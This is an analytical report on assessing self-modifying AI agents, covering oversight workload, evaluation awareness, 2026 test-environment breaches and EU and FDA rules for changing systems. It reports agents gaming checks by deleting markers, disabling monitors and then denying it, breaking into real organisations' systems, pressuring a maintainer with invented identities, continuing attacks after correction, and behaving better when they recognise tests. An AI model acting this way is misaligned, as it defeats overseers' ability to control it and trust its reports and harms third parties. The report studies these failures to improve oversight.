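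In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR (2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

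A more immediate concern for anyone completing a checklist is who sees what the agents are doing. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it went ahead. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. This may be a sensible use of people's limited attention, but a manager who answers "yes, we monitor our agents" on that basis is relying mainly on other software to do the monitoring.

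### Could an organisation assess the process instead?

Defenders of assessment can reasonably argue that an organisation doesn't need a new checklist for every change. It could assess the process that approves changes and let each approved change go ahead, much as a food inspector checks a bakery's ovens, records and hygiene instead of tasting every loaf. Regulators in several industries already accept change plans on this principle.

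An assessment of the approval process should stay current longer than an assessment of the system it governs, because the process should change much less often. In the model, this means a lower r, the rate of important changes. If the process changes in some important way once a year, then with monthly reviews the assessment would be out of date only about 4% of the time, even if the agent edits itself every night.

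The process has to be good enough to deserve this trust, and Gong and colleagues set out much of what that would take. They measure the effect of an update by testing the old and new versions under the same conditions:

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J*, E*) − r(Sₜ; J*, E*)

Here r is the measured risk, S is the system before or after the update, J* is a fixed evaluator and E* is a fixed test environment. A positive result means the measured risk has gone up. If the evaluator also changed, a new version might look safer only because the scoring had become more lenient.

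The process has to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version. If it only checked that each update raised the rate of harmful actions by less than one percentage point, thirty nightly updates could add almost 30 points without a rejection. Gong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to follow the whole sequence of updates.

Fixed tests can miss new behaviour in a system that changes itself. For example, a coding agent that once got around a permission check directly may learn to alter the program that runs the test instead. The organisation therefore needs new tests to look for unfamiliar failures, as well as old ones to compare results over time. It also needs saved versions of the system so that it can go back to an earlier one if it discovers a problem late.

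Software can do part of this work. *SAHOO* (2026) presents a method that monitors a system's output for drift in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution, and enforces fixed constraints as the system improves. Its developers found that performance improved on three types of task while alignment stayed stable, which is useful evidence that self-improvement and safety can go together. They leave for later work whether the drift detector can withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, which matters a great deal if the system under review stands to gain from passing.

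#### When the system proposes the changes

An episode with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how that can go wrong. Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like output from a tool it had never run, including invented test results. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this. They added special markers to the records of real tool use, then checked Claude's ordinary text for the same markers, which would indicate an imitation. Agents that were better at avoiding imitations scored higher, up to a maximum of 2.

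One agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the records, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though Claude could still invent tool results. Another agent had made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67. A process that approved the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that disabled the check.

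The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they did not. But hiding the code was not enough, because the agent could still alter the records that the checker relied on. All the evidence, from the log to the final score, has to be out of the system's reach. Someone also has to read the changes that do unexpectedly well. That is possible with 80 versions in two weeks, but much harder when reviewers already can't keep up with the code.

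#### When the system judges the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents but not the procedure that kept the archive and chose which agents to modify next. Zhang and colleagues left changing that procedure for future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a later system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

The case for assessing the process is weaker if the system can edit the procedure. Gong and colleagues point out that an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but a revised approval procedure that skips a security check can affect many later updates. The organisation would then need to assess whatever approves changes to the procedure, then whatever approves changes to that, and so on. It can stop only at something the system can't alter, such as a test set on a separate machine or a person with the authority and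 time to reject a change. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute because it is likely to miss the same problems as the first.

Assessing the process therefore works best for changes to memory, tools and instructions, where an outside program can block each change until it passes the tests. It is harder for retraining, because a training run may damage behaviour that nobody thought to test. It is least reliable for a model that helps to build its successor, since the same model may have written the code, produced the training data and rated the results. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* describes it as still an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes with no human input.

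### Can a system certify a stronger successor?

In theory, the system could avoid this problem by proving that each change is safe before making it. The original Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, an extra testing tool might help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how its model was trained and on the task. They therefore replaced proof with tests, which cover only the situations someone thought to include.

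Mathematical logic sets a further limit, even for a system that is excellent at proofs. Suppose an agent will accept a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor, in turn, acts whenever it can prove that an action is safe. The agent then has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, stands in the way. Write □P for "P is provable" in a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The theorem then states:

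if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P

If an agent's successor reasons by the same rules as the agent, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove one of the successor's conclusions trustworthy only when it can already prove that conclusion itself. It therefore can't approve the successor's future reasoning in general, as certification would require. The same limit applies to a successor with stronger rules, because that successor can prove everything the agent can, and trusting all its proofs would include trusting all the agent's own. The agent can give general approval only to a successor with weaker rules, so each successor in a long line would have to reason by weaker rules than the one before.

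The limit is narrower than it sounds, because "stronger" refers to the rules of proof, and a successor may be much faster and more skilful while using weaker rules. The agent can also check the successor's proofs one at a time, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Today's AI systems don't prove that their actions are safe, so the theorem doesn't explain why an agent deleted its markers. It does mean that a system can't guarantee the safety of all its more powerful descendants in advance by reasoning alone.

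An organisation can avoid needing such a proof by limiting what any successor can do. A stop control on a separate machine works the same way whatever rules the successor reasons by, provided the successor can't get around it. The organisation has to test this for each new version, because the last version's failure to get around the control is weak evidence that a more capable one will also fail.

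## Can oversight and testing questions be answered for a system that acts largely on its own?

A stop control only helps if someone decides to use it in time. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents during a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff investigated and let the test continue. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, OpenAI could truthfully have answered "yes" to a question about whether it could stop the test.

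### What the three kinds of overseer need

ALTAI's three forms of oversight differ in when a person steps in, and so in what that person needs. With the purchasing agent, a human in the loop approves each order. That person needs a few minutes per order, access to the emails and quotes behind it, enough knowledge of the market to recognise a bad price, and permission to refuse even if a delivery then runs late. A human on the loop doesn't have to review most orders but needs an alert before the money leaves the account. A human in command might be a purchasing director who lets the agent buy printer paper but not medical supplies. She needs evidence about the agent's record and wider effects, and the authority to withdraw it even after the company has come to depend on it.

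The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether overseers have received specific training and whether they can stop the system. Its oversight questions don't cover how many decisions each person has to check or what that person can see while checking. A company could answer "yes" to both questions if it had one well-trained employee with a stop button, even if that employee had to check 5,000 orders a day.

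The information an overseer sees matters most when the agent itself supplies it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for people to be able to trace an agent's goals, tool calls and memory updates, and distinguishes evidence that someone can test from a story that merely justifies the outcome. For example, CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports an incident at OpenAI in October 2026 in which an agent removed its own monitor during a coding job, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had not established whether such agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. In either case, a programmer who relied on the agent's own account would have wrongly recorded that the monitor was still in place.

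Detecting a problem can take far longer than stopping it. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, so nearly all the exposure came before anyone knew about it.

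Telling an agent that it is wrong does not necessarily stop it either. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed its model Mythos 5's behaviour in that test and found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from its attack. The model continued even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. An overseer therefore needs a control that works whether or not the agent accepts the correction.

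### How many reviewers would it take?

For a large developer, the workload alone can rule out a human in the loop. Mint's figure of about 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform gives a starting point. The other numbers here are assumptions. Call an action consequential if it is hard to undo or affects someone outside the team, such as deleting data or sending an email to a customer. The number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is then:

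reviewers = N × a × f / c

Here N is the number of agents, a is the number of consequential actions each agent takes per hour, f is the share of those actions that go to a person, and c is the number of actions one reviewer can check per hour. At five minutes per check, c is 12.

| Consequential actions per agent | Total per hour | Reviewers on duty if people check all | Reviewers on duty if people check 1 in 100 |
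|---|---|---|---|
| Two an hour | 60,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| One a day | 1,250 | 104 | 1 |
| One a week | 179 | 15 | Fewer than 1 |

The top row would require 24,000 reviewers, each working 35 hours a week, to cover nights and weekends. An ordinary department could handle the bottom row. So a company can keep people in the loop if it strictly limits which actions an agent may take, and the definition of "consequential" matters more than how fast the reviewers work. A company under pressure to save money could also make the problem look smaller by narrowing that definition.

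The last column looks manageable even in the top row, but how well the review works depends on the software that selects one action in a hundred. Suppose one consequential action in 10,000 is harmful, or six an hour. If the software refers 90% of these to reviewers, its 600 referrals an hour include between five and six harmful actions, and each reviewer sees one about every nine hours. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see, the two stages together catch 72%, and about 40 harmful actions a day get through.

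Those percentages are guesses, but a company can measure its own by planting known bad actions among the real ones and counting how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer stops. Without that count, an outsider who reads "yes, a person reviews flagged actions" can't tell what share of harmful actions are flagged.

Companies can also review a system's actions afterwards, but this creates a backlog. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. If each incident took one person a day to investigate, 20,000 incidents would take that person about 90 years of work.

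### How well do people catch an AI's mistakes?

The 80% in that calculation may be too high. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points.

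This was a small trial with invented patients, but in some ways the doctors had an easier task than someone who supervises agents. They had a short list of cases and could consult other references. Errors affected half the cases, so an alert doctor had a good chance of noticing a problem. A reviewer who encounters one harmful action in nine hours gets much less warning.

Training may also wear off if people stop doing the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real,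 it affects anyone who must take over when an agent fails, so an answer about training needs a date and a recent test of the person's unaided skill.

People do sometimes catch serious attempts. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Conditions were close to ideal for a human in the loop, because the maintainer knew the project well, had only one proposal to consider and lost nothing by saying no. The same person might well have approved the code with 60 proposals to review in a morning. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

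### Does a passed test predict behaviour in use?

Testing seems to avoid the problem of tired reviewers, since a company can examine an agent thoroughly before it starts work. But a "yes" to "did you test it?" is informative only if the agent behaves under test as it will in use. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, express the difficulty in a formula:

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P_deploy

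Here m(a, s) measures how well agent a behaves in situation s, and T(a) is the average of m(a, s) over P_deploy, the situations the agent will meet in use. Testers draw their situations from a different collection, which tends to be tidier and to leave out rare events with serious consequences. This mismatch, called the "representativeness gap", makes a test score unreliable even if the agent has not detected that it is being tested.

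The number of tests also limits what testing can show about an agent's reliability. Qi and colleagues applied one set of safety improvements to 13 agent systems, and two then achieved a perfect profile on 100 scenarios. Even if 100 tests are a fair sample of real use, an agent that passes them all could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, because an agent with that rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test.

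Detecting rarer failures can take an unmanageable number of runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This estimate is crude because the risk depended heavily on how each test was set up. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, nine of them among its 43 runs of Mythos 5.

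#### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may alter its behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models to make this judgement, the scores don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, or changes its behaviour as a result.

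Developers count how often models say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, some kinds of bad behaviour increased, which suggests that the model behaved better because it recognised the test. By February 2026, this problem had disrupted an outside assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the evaluator Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in preliminary tests that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

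A rate such as 13% is difficult to interpret. It reflects only what a model writes down, so the true rate may be higher. It also depends on how artificial the tests look, so figures from different developers are not comparable. A model that mentions a test may also behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much recognition could matter. If a model recognises a share q of its tests, the rate of bad behaviour that testers measure is:

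measured rate = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₂

Here b₁ is the rate of bad behaviour when the model recognises a test, and b₂ is the rate when it does not. Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 0.5% of those and in 5% of all other interactions. The testers would measure a rate of 1.4%, less than a third of the 5% that users would experience. If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, b₁ equals b₂ and the test is accurate however often the model recognises it. So a developer needs to report the difference between the two rates as well as how often the model mentions a test.

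#### When the model takes reality for a test

The formula assumes that a model never mistakes real use for a test. A model that behaves well only when it judges the stakes to be real can do harm if it makes that mistake. The incidents at Anthropic make the assumption doubtful. The company's prompts falsely stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In the run with Mythos 5, the model's written reasoning at first recognised that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then returned to the conclusion that everything was staged, and real computers ran its malicious software.

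In all four runs that involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real but continued anyway. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Test conditions can also differ from use in ways unrelated to what a model recognises. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a new test to measure how readily a model would compromise its surroundings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurement, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Testing only the public product would therefore have revealed very little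 about the same model inside the company's laboratory. Anyone answering "did you test it?" has to name the version, the instructions and the safeguards that were switched on.

### What three organisations believed about their own tests

In the summer of 2026, three organisations that build or test the most advanced AI systems turned out to be wrong about their own test environments, even though few organisations are better placed to assess an AI system.

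| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believed | It had tested and validated an isolated environment | The environment had no internet access | Open internet access was an acceptable risk |
| What proved false | The environment contained flaws that nobody knew about | Internet access was live | Newer models used the access to target real people |
| First known sign | Staff saw disallowed internet access in late May | None until the company searched its records in July | Alert on 28 July |
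| Who found the incident | Hugging Face reported a breach on 16 July; an alert led OpenAI to its own agents on 19–20 July | Anthropic, on 23–24 July; the earliest case dated from April | AISI's security team |
| When outsiders learned of its role | 21 July | Organisations notified from 27 July; public report on 30 July | GitHub and other affected parties notified before publication |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public within about a week of understanding what had happened, but reaching that understanding took much longer. OpenAI's disclosure came about eight weeks after its first sign of a problem, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion, so their silence was no evidence that Anthropic's tests were safe.

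Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, in records it already held. It started looking only because OpenAI had published a case of its own. Someone could have done the same search in May, and an annual checklist would have been a reasonable occasion for it.

Most of what outsiders know about these beliefs comes from the organisations' own accounts. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective its safeguards and its own investigation were. The outside check therefore covers what the agents did much better than what the company should have known. According to The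 Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the causes, and expects these could take weeks or months.

### Which questions would have exposed the problem?

Several of ALTAI's questions would have helped if the answers had required evidence. One is whether the team has mechanisms to detect and respond to adverse effects. OpenAI could naturally have answered "yes", because it had invested heavily in software that monitors its models' written reasoning. A list of the activities the software covered would have shown that these evaluations were missing. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the question is worded too narrowly. It covers effects on users and on people subject to the system's decisions, so a team might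 not consider another company's servers.

Another question requires methods of verification and validation, with documentation such as logs. For Anthropic, useful evidence would have been a dated record of trying to reach the internet from the test machine. The attempt would have succeeded, exposing the misunderstanding before the first run. A signed statement from Irregular, the partner security firm that built the environment, would not have been enough, because neither company knew the machine had internet access.

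ALTAI also includes a question about whether there is a process to measure and assess risks continuously. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. An answer that gave the date of the last judgment and the models it covered would have shown that the judgment was out of date.

The fourth relevant question is whether there are tested fallback plans and procedures to trigger them. A drill at OpenAI might have revealed that what one team noticed in May would not reach the people who handled the security incident in July. The company has since told responders to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they can establish that the alert is a false alarm.

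Borg and colleagues found that ALTAI often reads like a checklist for a complete product, so a team using it might have asked none of these questions in time. All three incidents happened during testing, before or apart from any release. A developer that fills in the list shortly before launch has already run its riskiest experiments. To ask the questions in time, it would have to assess the test environment as a separate system before running the first model there.

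ALTAI's security questions also mostly treat the AI system as the target of attacks, such as manipulated training data or attempts to deceive the model. They cover damage from faults and misuse, but none addresses what the system might attack if its confinement failed.

### Were these ordinary configuration failures?

Some critics argue that the companies' own security lapses explain many of these events, according to the Associated Press. On this view, the incidents are weak evidence of whether checklists suit autonomous systems, because somebody left a connection open and a well-used checklist is good at catching that kind of mistake.

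The argument fits Anthropic's case well. The company itself considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Two organisations relied on a shared assumption that a five-minute check would have disproved. Even in this case, configuration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

It works less well for AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose. Some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured and made the task appear impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards riskier methods. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

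OpenAI's case fits the argument least. The company had tested the environment, but the agents defeated it through previously unknown flaws. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which may have strengthened the habit. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The evidence from training supports that conclusion, though it might also suit a developer that wants to seem less careless.

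A checklist could still have limited the damage at OpenAI. No checklist can include a flaw that nobody has discovered, but it can include a question about what would raise the alarm if the isolation failed. Answering that question with evidence in early July would have shown that the company's best monitors were not running on these tests.

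## How do law and other regulated industries approve systems that will change?

Under ALTAI, each team decides for itself which changes call for a new review. Regulators need a firmer rule. If every software update required fresh approval, a manufacturer might put off fixing a known fault, but if none did, a product could drift far from the approved version. The EU's AI Act, US medical device law and aviation engineering all address this problem in ways similar enough to compare.

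### Who may assess their own system under the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that developed them. Annex I of the Act covers products regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and their safety components. Annex III lists purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

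Much of this is self-assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas use "internal control", which involves no outside body. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

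The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition. A provider in this area may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Most of those standards were still in preparation in May 2026, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) on the legal blog Data Protection Report. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which for many medical devices means an outside assessment.

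A company that sells a hiring agent will therefore assess it alone, much as it would with ALTAI. But it must also compile detailed technical documentation, declare in writing that the system complies, and register it in an EU database. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties should reduce the guesswork that the Norwegian assessors faced because they lacked documents. They don't settle disagreements about what is fair, and nobody outside the company has to review the evidence before the agent is used. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas too, and must consider how well internal control works when deciding whether to do so.

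Before that, providers also decide whether the Annex III rules apply to them at all. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision, must document that assessment and register the system in the EU database. The authorities then have a record of the conclusion and can overrule it. In New York, by contrast, outsiders could not tell which employers had decided that the hiring law didn't cover their tools.

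Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change the purpose. By the same reasoning, removing the human doesn't make a system high-risk. The purchasing agent and the self-editing maintenance agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, however little anyone supervised them. The developers of the general-purpose models that these agents use have separate duties and their own code of practice.

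### When does a change make a new system?

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, paraphrases the definition as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

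CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. In its other examples, the retailer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. These are harder to classify because the system's purpose stays the same, but each change may affect who gets a job.

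Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that rewrites its own instructions fits that description reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the condition that the provider determined the changes. A provider can determine that a model will retrain every month on the same kind of data, but if an agent chooses its own edits, the provider has determined only that it will make edits.

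A provider might try to avoid this rule by writing in its documentation that the agent "may modify its code to improve performance", then claiming to have foreseen every change. On CERRE's reading this would fail, because changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. That is the better reading, since otherwise one sentence in the documentation would make the rule ineffective. The question is not yet settled, however, because the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on modification in June 2026 and no court has had to apply the rule.

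Providers also choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. With a broader scope, fewer later changes count as unforeseen. Under internal control, the same company chooses the scope and judges whether it is safe, which is probably the exemption's main weakness.

A hundred small updates may also add up to a different system, even if none is substantial by itself. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification. Gong and colleagues wanted something similar for self-improving systems, and such a check would be worthwhile for any system that changes weekly. Otherwise, CERRE wants the rule to exempt routine updates so that it doesn't discourage providers from improving their products. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported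 or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Exempting routine updates would benefit these companies, but the concern about delayed fixes is still reasonable.

Under existing EU guidance on product law, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. This helps less with neural networks. Borg and colleagues relied on the principle that changing anything changes everything, and if that is right, a provider can rarely say which aspects of a network retraining did not change.

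A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's system also needs information about it. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specify that the original supplier must provide sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. But a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably add this to their terms.

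### What the provider must do after the sale

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act concerns feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. For example, if a hiring system slightly favours men and is retrained on records of who was hired, each new training set contains more hired men and the preference grows. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loop that remains. This is stronger than ALTAI's question about whether a system's operation can invalidate its assumptions, because it requires a remedy. But it covers biased outputs, so it does not clearly apply to a coding agent that learns to bypass a permission check.

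Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This requirement is binding, unlike the similar one in ALTAI's glossary, but Article 14 does not limit how many decisions one person may have to check in an hour.

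Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to establish whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. This provision comes closer to continuous assessment than any other in the Act. However, CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and that a vendor with thousands of online customers can't see what each of them has built. Those responsible for monitoring may therefore not know that a system has changed.

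None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private firm could therefore sell a self-editing hiring agent in November 2027 and remain exempt until the agent's design changed significantly. The firm would have little reason to raise the open question of whether the agent's own edits count as design changes.

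The Omnibus also lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. Systems that process text, images or sound have separate codes. Agents appear only as an example under the last code, for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same exemption. In December 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The plan has three parts:

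- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will apply to all devices or only to some.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

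The guidance recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and adapting the device to a particular group of patients within its approved use.

When a new version passes every test in the protocol, the manufacturer can release it without another application. It can't release a version that fails. Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes to the plan itself generally need the FDA's approval too, which matters for systems that could otherwise edit the procedure for approving their own changes.

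The FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, but for most Annex III systems in the EU, only the provider does. The FDA would probably reject a vague entry such as "improvements to the algorithm", whereas in Europe it might go unnoticed until something went wrong. Approval in advance doesn't prove that the plans work. The best evidence would come from comparing recalls and reported injuries between devices that changed under a plan and similar devices whose makers applied for each change separately.

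### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Aviation engineers can use run-time assurance, which doesn't require them to examine the changes. A complex component controls the aircraft while a much simpler monitor checks its behavior. If the component is about to cause something unsafe, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and ASTM International published a standard for applying it to unmanned aircraft in 2017.

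The F-16 fighter has carried a related system since 2014, with the pilot as the complex component. A computer continually calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up before hitting the ground. If the pilot has not pulled up by almost the last possible moment, perhaps after losing consciousness in a tight turn, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and climbs.

A drone that has to stay inside a fenced area shows why the monitor can be so simple. The monitor must start braking when the distance to the boundary falls to:

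d = vτ + v² / (2b)

v is the fastest the drone could be flying when the brakes take effect, τ is the delay before they do, and b is the deceleration they produce. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, d is 30 metres. At 20 metres a second, it is 110 metres.

The formula does not depend on how the drone chooses its route. A neural network could steer the drone and retrain itself every night, and the drone would still stop before the fence. Engineers have to verify only the position sensor, a few lines of arithmetic and the brakes, not the network. This is a great advantage for a self-modifying system, because the assurance remains valid when the system changes.

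But the guarantee is narrow. The monitor keeps the drone away from the fence but not from a person standing inside it. The formula also fails if a strong tailwind makes the brakes less effective than the engineers assumed. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the wider practice in safety engineering, which is to define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and trigger a safe fallback. They want similar evidence for AI agents in critical infrastructure, including monitors that run while the agent works.

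### A diagnostic model that may retrain

The AI Act's exemption, the FDA's plans and run-time assurance share a method. Someone approves a limited range of behaviour in advance, a test or monitor checks that the system stays within it, and a safe response follows if it doesn't. For the Act and the FDA, that response is to hold back the new version, and for the drone it is to brake.

The hospital's pneumonia classifier suits this method well. Suppose that at approval it finds 94% of pneumonia cases, and that the manufacturer may retrain it every three months on new X-rays from the same makes of machine. The numbers here are invented, but a real plan would have the same structure. Each new version must meet three conditions:

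1. It finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases.
2. It correctly clears at least 85% of patients who don't have pneumonia.
3. It flags between 15% and 25% of all patients.

The manufacturer can't measure the first figure exactly, so the plan should apply the limit to the low end of the margin of error:

lower limit = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of cases the new version found in the test and n is the number of pneumonia patients tested. With 400 patients, a version that finds 93% of cases has a lower limit of 90.9% and passes. One that finds 92% has a lower limit of 89.8%, so the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use.

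If only 40 of the 400 patients are over 80 and the new version finds 37 of their 40 cases, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 86% for that group. The classifier may be just as good for older patients, but the test includes too few of them to show it. The plan would need to test far more patients over 80 or set a separate rule for their scans.

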